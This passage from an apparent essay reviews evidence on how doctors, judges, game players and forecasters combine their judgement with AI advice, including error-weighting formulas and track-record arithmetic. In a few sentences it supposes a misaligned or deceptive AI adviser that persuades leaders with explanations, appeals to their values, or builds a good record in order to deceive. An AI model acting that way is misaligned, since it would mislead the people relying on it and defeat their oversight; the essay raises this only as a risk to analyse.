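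Explanations do not reliably protect people from such errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the AI gave a visual explanation. In the skin-disease study, the passages from medical sources appeared to have a similar effect. When the AI was right and the doctor had been wrong, doctors who thought a passage supported the AI's answer adopted it 77% of the time, compared with 34% for those who saw no support. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors who saw support kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 for those who saw none. These last numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the passages, so they cannot be sure that the passages caused the difference.

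Chanda's data also show how often an override was right. The doctor was initially wrong and the AI right on 171 answers, and the doctor corrected 110 of them (64%). The doctor was initially right and the AI wrong on 48 answers, and the doctor kept the right answer on 31 of them (65%). So of the 92 cases in which only one of the two was right and the doctor rejected the AI's answer, the doctor was right in 31, about a third. If the doctors had adopted every answer the AI gave, they would have got 644 of the 736 answers right instead of 608. Perfect judgement about when to defer would have raised that to 692.

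Helping doctors tell good advice from bad is therefore more useful than urging them to trust the AI more or less. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested one way of doing this with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy record and, for each case, a rating with a coloured traffic light, which averaged the judgements of three AI models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher, although the true gain could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 points. The method depends on the rating models not making the same mistakes as ChatGPT-5.1.

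### How radiologists combine their reading with the AI's

The trials above show that doctors use AI imperfectly, but not what they do wrong. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They hired 227 professional radiologists to judge from chest X-rays how likely patients were to have various conditions. The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone, or the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. An answer counted as accurate if it agreed with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

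The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists moved their own probabilities towards the AI's. Their accuracy improved when the AI was highly confident and got worse when it was uncertain. It also improved on cases where the radiologists had been unsure and got worse on cases where they had been confident.

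A radiologist who correctly combined their own reading with the AI's prediction would never do worse on average for having seen the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the radiologists' answers and found two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own, as students did with advice in the advice experiments. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. If two people read the same report and reach the same conclusion, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had read a separate report.

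In the researchers' analysis, the first mistake alone would reduce the benefit of the AI's help but not eliminate it. The second can make a person do worse with help than without it. They conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, a hospital would do best to give most cases either to the AI or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. The experiment used an AI from 2019, and a better one would presumably be given more of the cases.

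### The arithmetic of combining two estimates

A standard formula shows why both mistakes matter. Suppose a general and an AI each estimate how many weeks a besieged ally can hold out. Neither is biased, but both make errors. Let h be the typical size of the general's error (its standard deviation) and a the typical size of the AI's. Let r be the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the two always err together in the same direction. If the final estimate gives a weight of w to the AI and 1 − w to the general, the variance of its error is:

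w²a² + (1 − w)²h² + 2w(1 − w)rha

The weight that makes this as small as possible is:

best weight on the AI = (h² − rha) / (h² + a² − 2rha)

Suppose the general is typically off by two weeks and the AI by one, so h = 2 and a = 1. If their errors are unrelated, the best weight on the AI is 0.8, which gives an error variance of 0.8. The AI alone has an error variance of 1, so including the general's opinion improves the estimate. The table shows the error variance for other weights.

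| Weight on the AI | Error variance, r = 0 | Error variance, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the general alone) | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.35 | 1.81 | 2.27 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| 1 (the AI alone) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A general who gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.35, slightly below the average in the advice experiments, would do much better than without it but worse than the AI alone. The same pattern appeared in most of the medical trials. To beat the AI, the general would have to give its advice a weight of more than 0.6, even if their errors were unrelated.

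When r = 0.5, the best weight on the AI is exactly 1, and the general's opinion adds nothing. A general who overlooked the correlation would give the AI a weight of 0.8 and get a variance of 1.12, again worse than the AI alone. The same mistake can harm a person who is more accurate than the AI on a particular case. If the general were off by one week and the AI by two, with r = 0.5, the general would do best to ignore the AI. Treating the errors as unrelated would give the AI a weight of 0.2 and raise the variance from 1 to 1.12. This mistake may be why the radiologists did worse on cases where they were confident and the AI was not.

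The human estimate stops helping once r, the correlation between the human's and the AI's errors, reaches a/h, the ratio of the AI's typical error to the human's. As advisers improve, this ratio shrinks, so even a slight correlation makes the human's estimate useless. If the general's typical error were ten weeks and the AI's were one week, a correlation of 0.1 would be enough. Even with no correlation, including the general's estimate would improve on the AI by only about 1%. But giving the AI's estimate a weight of only 0.35 would raise the typical error from one week to about 6.5 weeks.

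The formula applies to numerical estimates and assumes that everyone's accuracy stays the same from case to case. In practice accuracy varies, and a person who could recognise the cases where the AI does badly would do better than any fixed weight allows.

### Human-AI synergy across many tasks

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 74 studies on tasks from classifying images to writing code, found that a person and an AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Neither explanations from the AI nor statements of its confidence changed this.

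The formula suggests a reason. People who lean towards their own opinion lose little when they are the better partner and much more when they are the worse one. If they keep this habit, they should therefore lose the most with an adviser that is better than any human.

Habits can change, however, and most of these studies gave people little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined all 74. Participants typically had one session, no practice and about 30 decisions, and in only ten studies were any of them told the right answer after each decision. Synergy was −0.17 standard deviations in studies without this feedback and 0.12 in studies with it. A negative number means that the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The difference was larger when the AI explained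 its answers, with synergy of −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it.

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can find out whether the AI was right. The evidence is thin. Both positive estimates are uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero, and no study compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. If Berger and colleagues are right, leaders would find it particularly hard to benefit from explanations. A radiologist could in principle learn how good an AI is from a few hundred confirmed cases, but a president makes far fewer decisions about war.

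### Judges and hiring managers

Medical trials mostly use written cases, but researchers have studied two other professions through real decisions. In some American courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will misbehave if released before trial, and a judge decides whether to follow it. It is hard to tell who is right, because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed statistical methods to get around this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm when they overrode it.

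Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied managers at 15 companies that had introduced a test to predict how well applicants for low-skilled service jobs would do (*Discretion in Hiring*, 2018). Employees stayed about 15% longer after the test came in. Managers could still hire an applicant with a poor result over one with a better result, and some did so much more often than others. Those who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner, even when their applicant pools were similar to other managers'.

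These results resemble those from medicine, although the advisers were much simpler than a language model and the professionals saw the people they were judging. Most of these experienced judges did more harm than good when they overrode the advice. The exceptional judges show that overriding can help, but a court that wanted to keep only their overrides would first have to identify those judges, which takes many decisions with known outcomes.

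### The defence from private information

The main defence of overrides is that a professional often has relevant information that the system lacks. A judge hears the defendant speak, a manager meets the applicant, and a doctor sees how ill the patient looks. If the system is missing such information, following it blindly would be a mistake even if its advice is better on average.

Professionals sometimes have good reason to override a better adviser. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists were more accurate when they had the patient's history, which the AI did not have. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) compared three radiologists with eight leading algorithms on chest X-rays. The radiologists did not outperform the algorithms on average, but for three of the five conditions tested, at least two of the radiologists did better than the algorithms on a sizable minority of patients.

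Private information justifies an override only if the professional has it in that case and gives it the right weight. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from the bail study, where Angelova and colleagues found signs that the most successful judges were more likely to use relevant private information, while the others tended to overreact to striking events in a defendant's record or case. In Chanda's experiment, the doctors had no private information because they and the AI read the same question. They still overrode the AI in many cases where it was right, so professionals can believe they know better without having any additional information.

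Overrides in routine practice are harder to assess. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined hospitals where an AI checked scans for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists confirmed 84.1% of the clots that the AI reported and agreed with 97.2% of its negative results. When they rejected a reported clot, they may have been correcting a false alarm or missing a real clot, and it is impossible to determine which from agreement rates alone.

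A leader can tell an oracle what she knows and see whether its advice changes, which a judge usually cannot do with a risk score. Suppose the commander advised to give up the city knows that an ally has secretly promised reinforcements. If the oracle changes its recommendation when she tells it about the promise, her objection was a good one, but if it doesn't, the promise no longer gives her a reason to override it. She could still justify overriding the advice if she cannot put what she knows into words, or if it is too sensitive to enter into the system.

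## How players received superhuman moves in Go, chess and Diplomacy

The AI systems outperformed most of the doctors and judges they advised but still made many mistakes. Board games show how people respond when the gap is much wider. The best commercial chess programs matched the best human players between 2002 and 2006 (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024, *Computers and chess masters*) and soon became too strong for any human. Go programs passed the best humans about ten years later.

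### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players knew this as a way to stop an opponent from expanding, but no professional would have used it so early in the game. One of the two commentators on an English-language broadcast called the move very surprising, and the other said he had thought it was a mistake. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recalls that commentators almost unanimously said no human would play it. AlphaGo's engineers found that the program had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose the move. Lee took more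 than 12 minutes to reply.

Opinion soon changed. Haikara noted in an interview with a member of the AlphaGo team that Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the previous October, had called the move strange but beautiful. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities until this move convinced him that it was creative. The Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun (2026) reports in *The Legendary Move Picked by the "Father of AlphaGo"* that people first thought the move was a mistake by AlphaGo and realised only later that it had decided the game.

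A contributor to *what was so great about move 37*, a discussion on LessWrong, doubts that this change of mind means much. He thinks people stretched the word "creative" to describe AlphaGo because Lee had lost. If he is right, the same move might have been called a blunder had AlphaGo lost that game. According to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), Lee won the fourth game, two games later, after AlphaGo answered his brilliant 78th move with a mistake. Someone who had learned from Move 37 to trust every AlphaGo move would have been wrong within the week.

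### Facing a surprising move and choosing one

Lee Sedol only had to find a good reply to Move 37, which AlphaGo had already played, so he did not need to believe in it. The assistant who placed the stone for AlphaGo had no say in the move.

If Lee had instead been playing another human, with AlphaGo as his adviser, and it had recommended Move 37, he would have had his own move in mind, and nearly every expert he respected would have told him the program was wrong. He would also have had to decide before he knew the result of the game, whereas most people came to accept the move only afterward. We don't know whether he would have played it. The 1 in 10,000 figure doesn't help, because it measures how likely a player is to choose the move unprompted. The chance that a player accepts it from a strong adviser must be higher, but nobody at the match could show how much higher.

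*How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts the second game of the 1997 match between the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and the IBM computer Deep Blue. The computer's subtle play so surprised Kasparov that he accused IBM of cheating, and he maintained the charge for nearly 20 years. His suspicion could not undo Deep Blue's moves, but a leader who suspected an AI adviser could reject its advice.

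### What Go professionals learned

In 2017 a stronger version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by three games to none. He said afterwards that "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong" about Go. Professionals then began learning from the programs, and researchers have measured their progress.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin and colleagues, 2023) analyses more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, it uses a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the program's preferred move. A smaller difference means a better decision. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more novel moves, meaning moves not played earlier in the recorded games,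 and these became associated with better decisions.

Two further studies, which Bilalić and colleagues summarise, suggest that the programs, rather than something else, caused the improvement in play after 2016. In one, the quality of professional moves stayed fairly level until early 2017, when a strong program became available for free. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. In the other, professionals in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while their colleagues outside the army did.

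The soldiers had presumably heard that AlphaGo beat Lee. If so, knowing that a machine played better than any human did little for their game, and the others improved because they could use one. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* is consistent with this. It describes an analysis in which an algorithm similar to AlphaGo's successor replayed 300 years of human games. The algorithm's choices matched the human players' increasingly often over that period, with a steep rise from 2017, when such an algorithm became public.

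Professionals also took up a style they used to avoid. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the fate of each part of the board depends on the others in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Since AlphaGo, players have left more of these connected fights unresolved. The level peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed high. However, the rise began after 2008, when Go programs were improving but still much weaker than professionals, so AlphaGo cannot explain all of it. Players still make more errors as the fights accumulate, while the best programs seem to make few at any stage.

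None of this shows professionals deferring to a machine, because they are not allowed to consult one during a tournament game. They studied the programs' moves at home, including ones that had at first seemed wrong, until they could see the point of them. By the time they played such a move in public, they were relying on their own judgement. That took months or years of practice, whereas a leader in a crisis would have only days.

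### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to speed up this kind of learning. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. The researchers wanted to find ideas in it that people did not have and teach them to some of the world's best players.

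When AlphaZero considers a move, it explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for patterns in its internal calculations that set the preferred one apart. They treated each pattern as a possible concept and kept only those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which ruled out 97.6% of them. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts weren't distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games compared with human games.

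In one example, White has strong pieces aimed at the black king, and most players would press the attack. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and regroups on the other side of the board. Although this relieves the pressure and gives Black time to respond, it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without an explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

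| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because they had only four participants. The improvement may have come from differences in puzzle difficulty, or from the grandmasters learning to look for strange moves. The researchers think the second explanation is less likely because grandmasters search for unusual ideas all the time, but they had no comparison group to test it.

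The grandmasters learned something from examples alone, but afterwards they still missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves. They knew that AlphaZero's move was the answer they were looking for, so the study tested whether they could find such a move. It did not test whether they would risk an important game on one they did not understand. Another of AlphaZero's plans gave up the queen for two lesser pieces and a long-term advantage. A player who followed it would have to keep playing well without the queen, so a program's best move is not always the best one for a weaker player.

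### Chess with an engine as partner

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", also called centaur chess, hoping that people and programs playing together would keep the game competitive. But according to Gwern, the human partners had become a liability by about 2007.

The gap has since become very large. Bilalić and colleagues give the program Stockfish 16 a rating of over 3550 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength from results, compared with 2851 for Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human. They put the program's chance of winning a game between them at about 99.9%, while the usual Elo formula gives it about 98% of the available points. Either way, a human who overruled the program would nearly always make its move worse. This fits the formula for combining two estimates, in which the human's opinion stops helping once the machine is good enough.

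Top players now use the programs mainly for training, and in chess the benefits have been gradual. Bilalić's team analysed 11.6 million moves from the games of leading players between 1985 and 2021. Play mostly improved steadily, except for a sharp gain among the best young players in the late 1990s. The best players showed no clear jump after programs like AlphaZero arrived, although Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero's influence had made him a very different player.

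### An adviser in Diplomacy

The closest test of whether people would follow a superhuman strategist comes from *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players control the European powers on the eve of the First World War. Players need allies, but they are free to lie to them when they negotiate in private. They then write their moves in secret and reveal them all at once. Whoever captures more than half of the 34 "supply centres" wins.

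Cicero, which Meta released in 2022, plays Diplomacy, including the negotiations. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 games between humans and copies of Cicero, of which Cicero won 20. It was better than the humans at choosing moves but worse at persuading people. When Cicero suggested a move that a human player had not planned, the player adopted it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% when the suggestion came from a human. The players knew that some of their opponents were AIs, and they took 14.4% of Cicero's messages for lies, compared with 7.1% of those from humans. Yet as far as the researchers' software could tell, Cicero broke its promises less often than people did.

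Cicero was a rival in those games, so the players had good reason to be wary of it. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) describes how members of the same team then turned it into an adviser with no pieces of its own. They called it Pholus, after a mythical centaur, with Kasparov's idea in mind. Their study covered 12 games, 41 players and 1,070 player turns. The players included veterans, found through *Diplomacy* websites and tournaments, and novices who didn't know the rules. Each player received a $70 gift card per game and up to $29 more for doing well.

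Each turn lasted ten minutes, and players entered their planned moves before negotiating. In every turn, the researchers randomly gave each player no advice, suggested moves, suggested messages to other players, or both. Players did not have to follow the advice and mostly ignored it.

| Players | Moves suggested | Moves accepted | Messages suggested | Messages accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 872 | 32.6% | 1,413 | 6.3% |
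| Veterans | 2,807 | 6.4% | 2,912 | 3.4% |

The veterans accepted suggested moves about a fifth as often as the novices did. In the advice experiments, people who knew more about a subject also gave advice less weight.

The advice nevertheless seems to have helped. Gu and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted how many supply centres a player would gain or lose in a turn. Players did worse by about 0.05 of a centre in turns without advice, and did best when they had both kinds. Suggested messages alone were associated with worse results. The model estimated that novices with advice did about as well as veterans. In the five games where novices received both kinds of advice, only one player was eliminated, whereas three or four usually are. In the other four games, the novices finished with more centres than they started with.

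The advice probably did not have a large effect. Cicero played the seats without a human player and won eight of the 12 games. It held 43 of the 84 seats, so it would have won about six games if everyone had played equally well. In the earlier study, where humans had no adviser, Cicero would have won 14 games by the same calculation, but it won 20. The advice may have narrowed Cicero's lead, but 12 games are too few to be sure.

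Gu and colleagues also conclude that reading advice can help a player who does not follow it. This may be partly because players reused advice they had rejected. Pholus once suggested the message "bounce in Galicia again?", and the player sent the same question in their own words. Players often did this, and they sometimes used individual moves from a set they had rejected as a whole. Because some advice counted as rejected was in fact followed, it is unclear how much players gained from advice they read and truly set aside. If they did gain from it, the simple account of an oracle's value is a little too pessimistic, because it gives a rejected recommendation no value. A commander who refused to give up the city might still prepare for the danger the oracle had pointed out.

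### What the acceptance rates leave out

The veterans' 6.4% is close to the 10% that the invented example gave for counterintuitive advice, but the two figures measure different things. Pholus produced new advice every time a player sent a message, so a veteran who sent five messages in a turn could see six sets of suggested moves. If she accepted only the last set, she would have followed the adviser that turn but accepted just 17% of the sets. Players therefore probably took advice in a larger share of turns than the table suggests.

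However, much of the advice matched what players already intended to do. At the start of a turn, an average of 80% of the moves novices had planned were also in Pholus's advice, and 46% of the time the two sets were identical. The overlap shrank by about a tenth by the end of the turn, so novices tended to move away from the advice as they negotiated. Gu and colleagues do not report how often players accepted moves that contradicted their plans, which would be the best available estimate of how often people follow counterintuitive advice.

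Players were also right to reject some of the advice. Pholus sometimes recommended attacking a power that the player wanted as an ally. The researchers suspect Pholus was pursuing the aims Cicero would have had in that position. Experienced players said the advice often matched their own moves and included some interesting ideas, but could be short-sighted when allies had to work together. In one game, a player who was about to lose Warsaw to Russia ignored a suggestion to send Russia misleading messages, asked Turkey for help instead, and kept the city.

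It is hard to say how many of the veterans' rejections were mistakes. Cicero had beaten strong players, which suggests that some of its moves were better than theirs, but it was also conducting the negotiations in those games. A person who has promised an ally something different cannot simply adopt Cicero's move, because breaking the promise does harm that Cicero's advice may not account for. A head of government would often be in the same position.

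### What games have that statecraft lacks

Go and chess players came to trust their programs under unusually good conditions, only some of which exist in *Diplomacy* and almost none of which exist in statecraft.

| | Go and chess | *Diplomacy* | Statecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixed | Fixed | Changeable, and sometimes broken |
| Information | Every move is visible | Plans are secret until the moves are revealed | Much is secret or false |
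| Result | Clear within hours | Clear within hours | Often takes years, and people dispute it |
| Repetition | Thousands of games, and any position can be replayed | Many games, but no two negotiations are alike | Each crisis happens once |

Fixed rules let a program practise against itself, as AlphaZero did, in exactly the game it will later play or advise on. Nobody can simulate international politics closely enough for this, so an oracle's training would always differ from real politics in ways its user could not fully know.

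Games end quickly and with a clear result, so everyone can see how good a program is. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives one version of AlphaGo an Elo rating of 5,185, while no human has exceeded 3,900. Governments have no comparable rating for their advisers.

Repetition matters most, because it lets players check a surprising move for themselves. A professional who thinks a program's move is a mistake can set up the position at home, play the reply she expects to refute it, and see how the program responds. She can repeat this as often as she likes, and each failed refutation gives her another reason to believe in the move and often a better idea of why it works. Given enough time, players can therefore check nearly all of a Go program's advice, and it is counterintuitive only to a player who has to decide during a game.

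This weakens the Go professionals' experience as evidence about leaders. It shows that experts will abandon old beliefs when they can test the alternative at no risk. In *Diplomacy*, where players had ten minutes and could not replay a negotiation, the veterans rejected most of the advice, even though the game had fixed rules and a clear winner.

Some government work is closer to Go because officials make many similar decisions and soon see the results, as when a treasury sells bonds every week or a navy plans routes for its supply ships. These officials could compare the adviser's choices with their own for a year before relying on them. The commander whose oracle advises her to give up the city has no similar past decisions to compare, and she cannot test the advice by playing out the position, as a Go player can.

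## What can stand in for understanding

People often act on advice they could not have worked out or justified on their own. Patients take drugs whose chemistry they do not know, and passengers board aircraft they could not design. A leader who receives counterintuitive advice could likewise look for support in a check on the result, an explanation, the adviser's record, or the agreement of other advisers.

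### Checking the result

A machine-checked mathematical proof is the clearest case of advice that people can safely accept without understanding it. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The proof may be so long that nobody will read it. It doesn't matter whether the author was careless or a machine built to deceive, because the checker rejects any proof with an invalid step.

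The user still has to trust the checker, which is short enough for experts to inspect. She also has to read the formal statement of the theorem, because a valid proof of the wrong statement is useless to her.

Strategy rarely offers anything like this. Whether giving up a city will win the war has no formal statement, and no axioms determine what the enemy will do. A war game can test a plan only against its designers' assumptions, and the commander cannot see how the plan works in practice until after acting on it.

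She can still check parts of the advice. If the oracle argues that the garrison would need 400 tonnes of supplies a day and that the only railway can carry 250, her staff can confirm both figures. She can also ask the oracle for predictions she can test before she has to decide, for example that the enemy will move two divisions south within ten days. If the divisions move, she has more reason to believe the rest, although a rival theory might have predicted the same thing. The central judgement, that losing the city now is better than holding it for eighteen months, remains unchecked.

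### Explanations

Explanations help a leader judge advice only if she finds them more convincing when the advice is right than when it is wrong. If every explanation convinces her, she will follow more advice without getting better at spotting bad advice.

Most experiments have found roughly this. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations seemed to help in earlier studies because the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often raised their scores. They ran studies with 1,626 people in which the AI was only about as accurate as the participants. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive and answered logic questions from the American law school admission test.

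On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its level of confidence got 89% right. Those who also saw which words had most influenced the AI got 88%. In none of the three tasks did adding explanations improve accuracy significantly over showing only the AI's answer and confidence. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped people even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes themselves.

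Language models write much more fluent explanations, but the results have been similar. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether students had passed a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive tone. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and much of the increase seemed to come from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations had a smaller effect on how often people followed the AI, possibly because their exaggerated language put people off.

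In a study by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People caught 40.0% of the AI's errors without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations still raised overall accuracy slightly, because following an adviser that is usually right improves accuracy even for someone who cannot tell when it is wrong. By the same logic, explanations from a superhuman oracle would probably bring a leader large gains. But a misaligned adviser's explanations would persuade her just as well, so they give her no protection against one.

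However, in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that explanations improved accuracy on the same kind of law school questions that Bansal's team had used, though not on visual puzzles. The AI was right on 60% of the law school questions. People who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, and people who also read its explanations got 72.5% right. People who read the explanations also corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the answers. Each group had only 20 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. Bansal's team had used explanations written by human experts, which helped less in Cohen's study than those written by ChatGPT-5.

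A likely reason for the success is that everything needed to answer a law school question is on the page, so a careful reader can check the answer by working through the explanation and looking for a faulty step. But an explanation of why to give up a city depends on claims about the enemy's plans and endurance, which the commander cannot confirm by reading more carefully.

People also care which reasons an adviser gives. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For each dilemma, participants read replies from three AI advisers and chose which adviser they would want to ask.

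| Recommended the option that the person's values favoured | Argued from the person's values | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Yes | No | 29% |
| No | Yes | 40% |

People therefore preferred an adviser who shared their reasons to one who shared only their conclusion. This suggests a leader might listen to a recommendation she dislikes if the oracle argues for it from her own goals. But shared reasons made no detectable difference between the two advisers who recommended the same option, so participants may have liked hearing a different view put in terms they accepted. The preference also faded when participants chose advisers for new tasks without seeing the replies. Park and colleagues did not measure whether anyone would have followed the advice, and a misaligned adviser could appeal to a leader's values as easily as an honest one.

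### The adviser's record

A leader who cannot judge the advice can still judge the adviser by how often it has been right. This requires more decisions with clear outcomes than most people would guess.

Suppose a leader is known to be right 60% of the time, and an adviser is really right 70% of the time. A standard formula gives the number of decisions needed to establish that the adviser is better:

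n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the leader's success rate and p₁ is the adviser's. The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where none exists to 5% in a two-sided test. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₀ = 0.6 and p₁ = 0.7, n is about 180. Over 180 decisions, the leader would be right 108 times on average and the adviser 126 times, a gap that luck rarely produces. Over 20 decisions, the averages would be 12 and 14, and luck often produces a gap of two.

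A president who chose between war and peace four times a year, far more often than most leaders do, would make 32 such choices in eight years in office and would need 45 years to make 180.

A much better adviser would prove itself sooner. It would need about 42 decisions if it was right 80% of the time, and about 16 if it was right 90% of the time. So a superhuman oracle might establish itself within two terms of this unusually warlike president. But the calculation makes other generous assumptions. It assumes that the leader's own success rate is already known. If she had to estimate it from a separate set of decisions, she would need about 360 of her own and 360 of the adviser's. It also assumes that the decisions are independent and that somebody can say afterwards who was right, though historians still dispute this about many wars. And it assumes that the adviser stays the same, though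 AI companies often replace their models, and that it did not build up a good record in order to deceive.

A government could test the oracle faster by asking it for hundreds of short-term forecasts, such as how an ally will vote next month or whether a rival will raise its tariffs. Checking these forecasts would show whether the oracle understands the world, but it would give weaker evidence about whether the oracle's plans are good, because a plan also depends on how others respond to it.

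### Hurricane forecasters and an AI they could not explain

Weather forecasters have recently built such a record for an AI. Traditional hurricane models calculate a storm's behaviour from the physics of the atmosphere. Google DeepMind's model instead learns patterns from past weather, and forecasters cannot say why it makes a particular prediction.

Before the 2025 season, Google let forecasters run the model on past storms, according to Norcross's *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* (2026). An official told WLRN that the US National Hurricane Center tested AI tools with its partners before using any of them for real decisions (*How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting*, 2026). The center began using AI models in its operations in late June 2025, according to The Straits Times (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026).

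*Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) reports a preliminary analysis of 13 storms by Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami. The DeepMind model's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 165 nautical miles on average, compared with 360 for the US government's main physics-based model. The DeepMind model also did better than the Center's official forecasts.

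In October 2025, while Hurricane Melissa was still a Category 1 storm, the Center predicted that it would reach Category 5, the highest category. The Center had never made such a forecast before, and it relied largely on the DeepMind model. Melissa struck Jamaica as a Category 5 storm. But in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025), the Center's science and operations officer said that performance over a whole season mattered more than success with one storm.

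A harder test came a year later with Hurricane Isaias. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that the Center kept its forecast close to DeepMind's from the start, although many physics-based models predicted a weaker storm on a different path. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that the conventional models had first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana. Isaias came ashore in the Florida Panhandle, as DeepMind's model had predicted. McNoldy still said of relying on it, "It makes us a little uncomfortable, because we like to know why".

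So within two seasons, experts with lives at stake came to follow a machine they could not explain over tools they had trusted for decades. The record also helped them choose between machines, since other AI weather models have done badly. Thirteen storms are far fewer than 180, but each storm yields many forecasts, and an error measured in miles is more informative than a simple right or wrong.

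Specialist forecasters still choose which models to rely on and how to combine their predictions because, an official told The Straits Times, a single model's prediction can change sharply from one run to the next.

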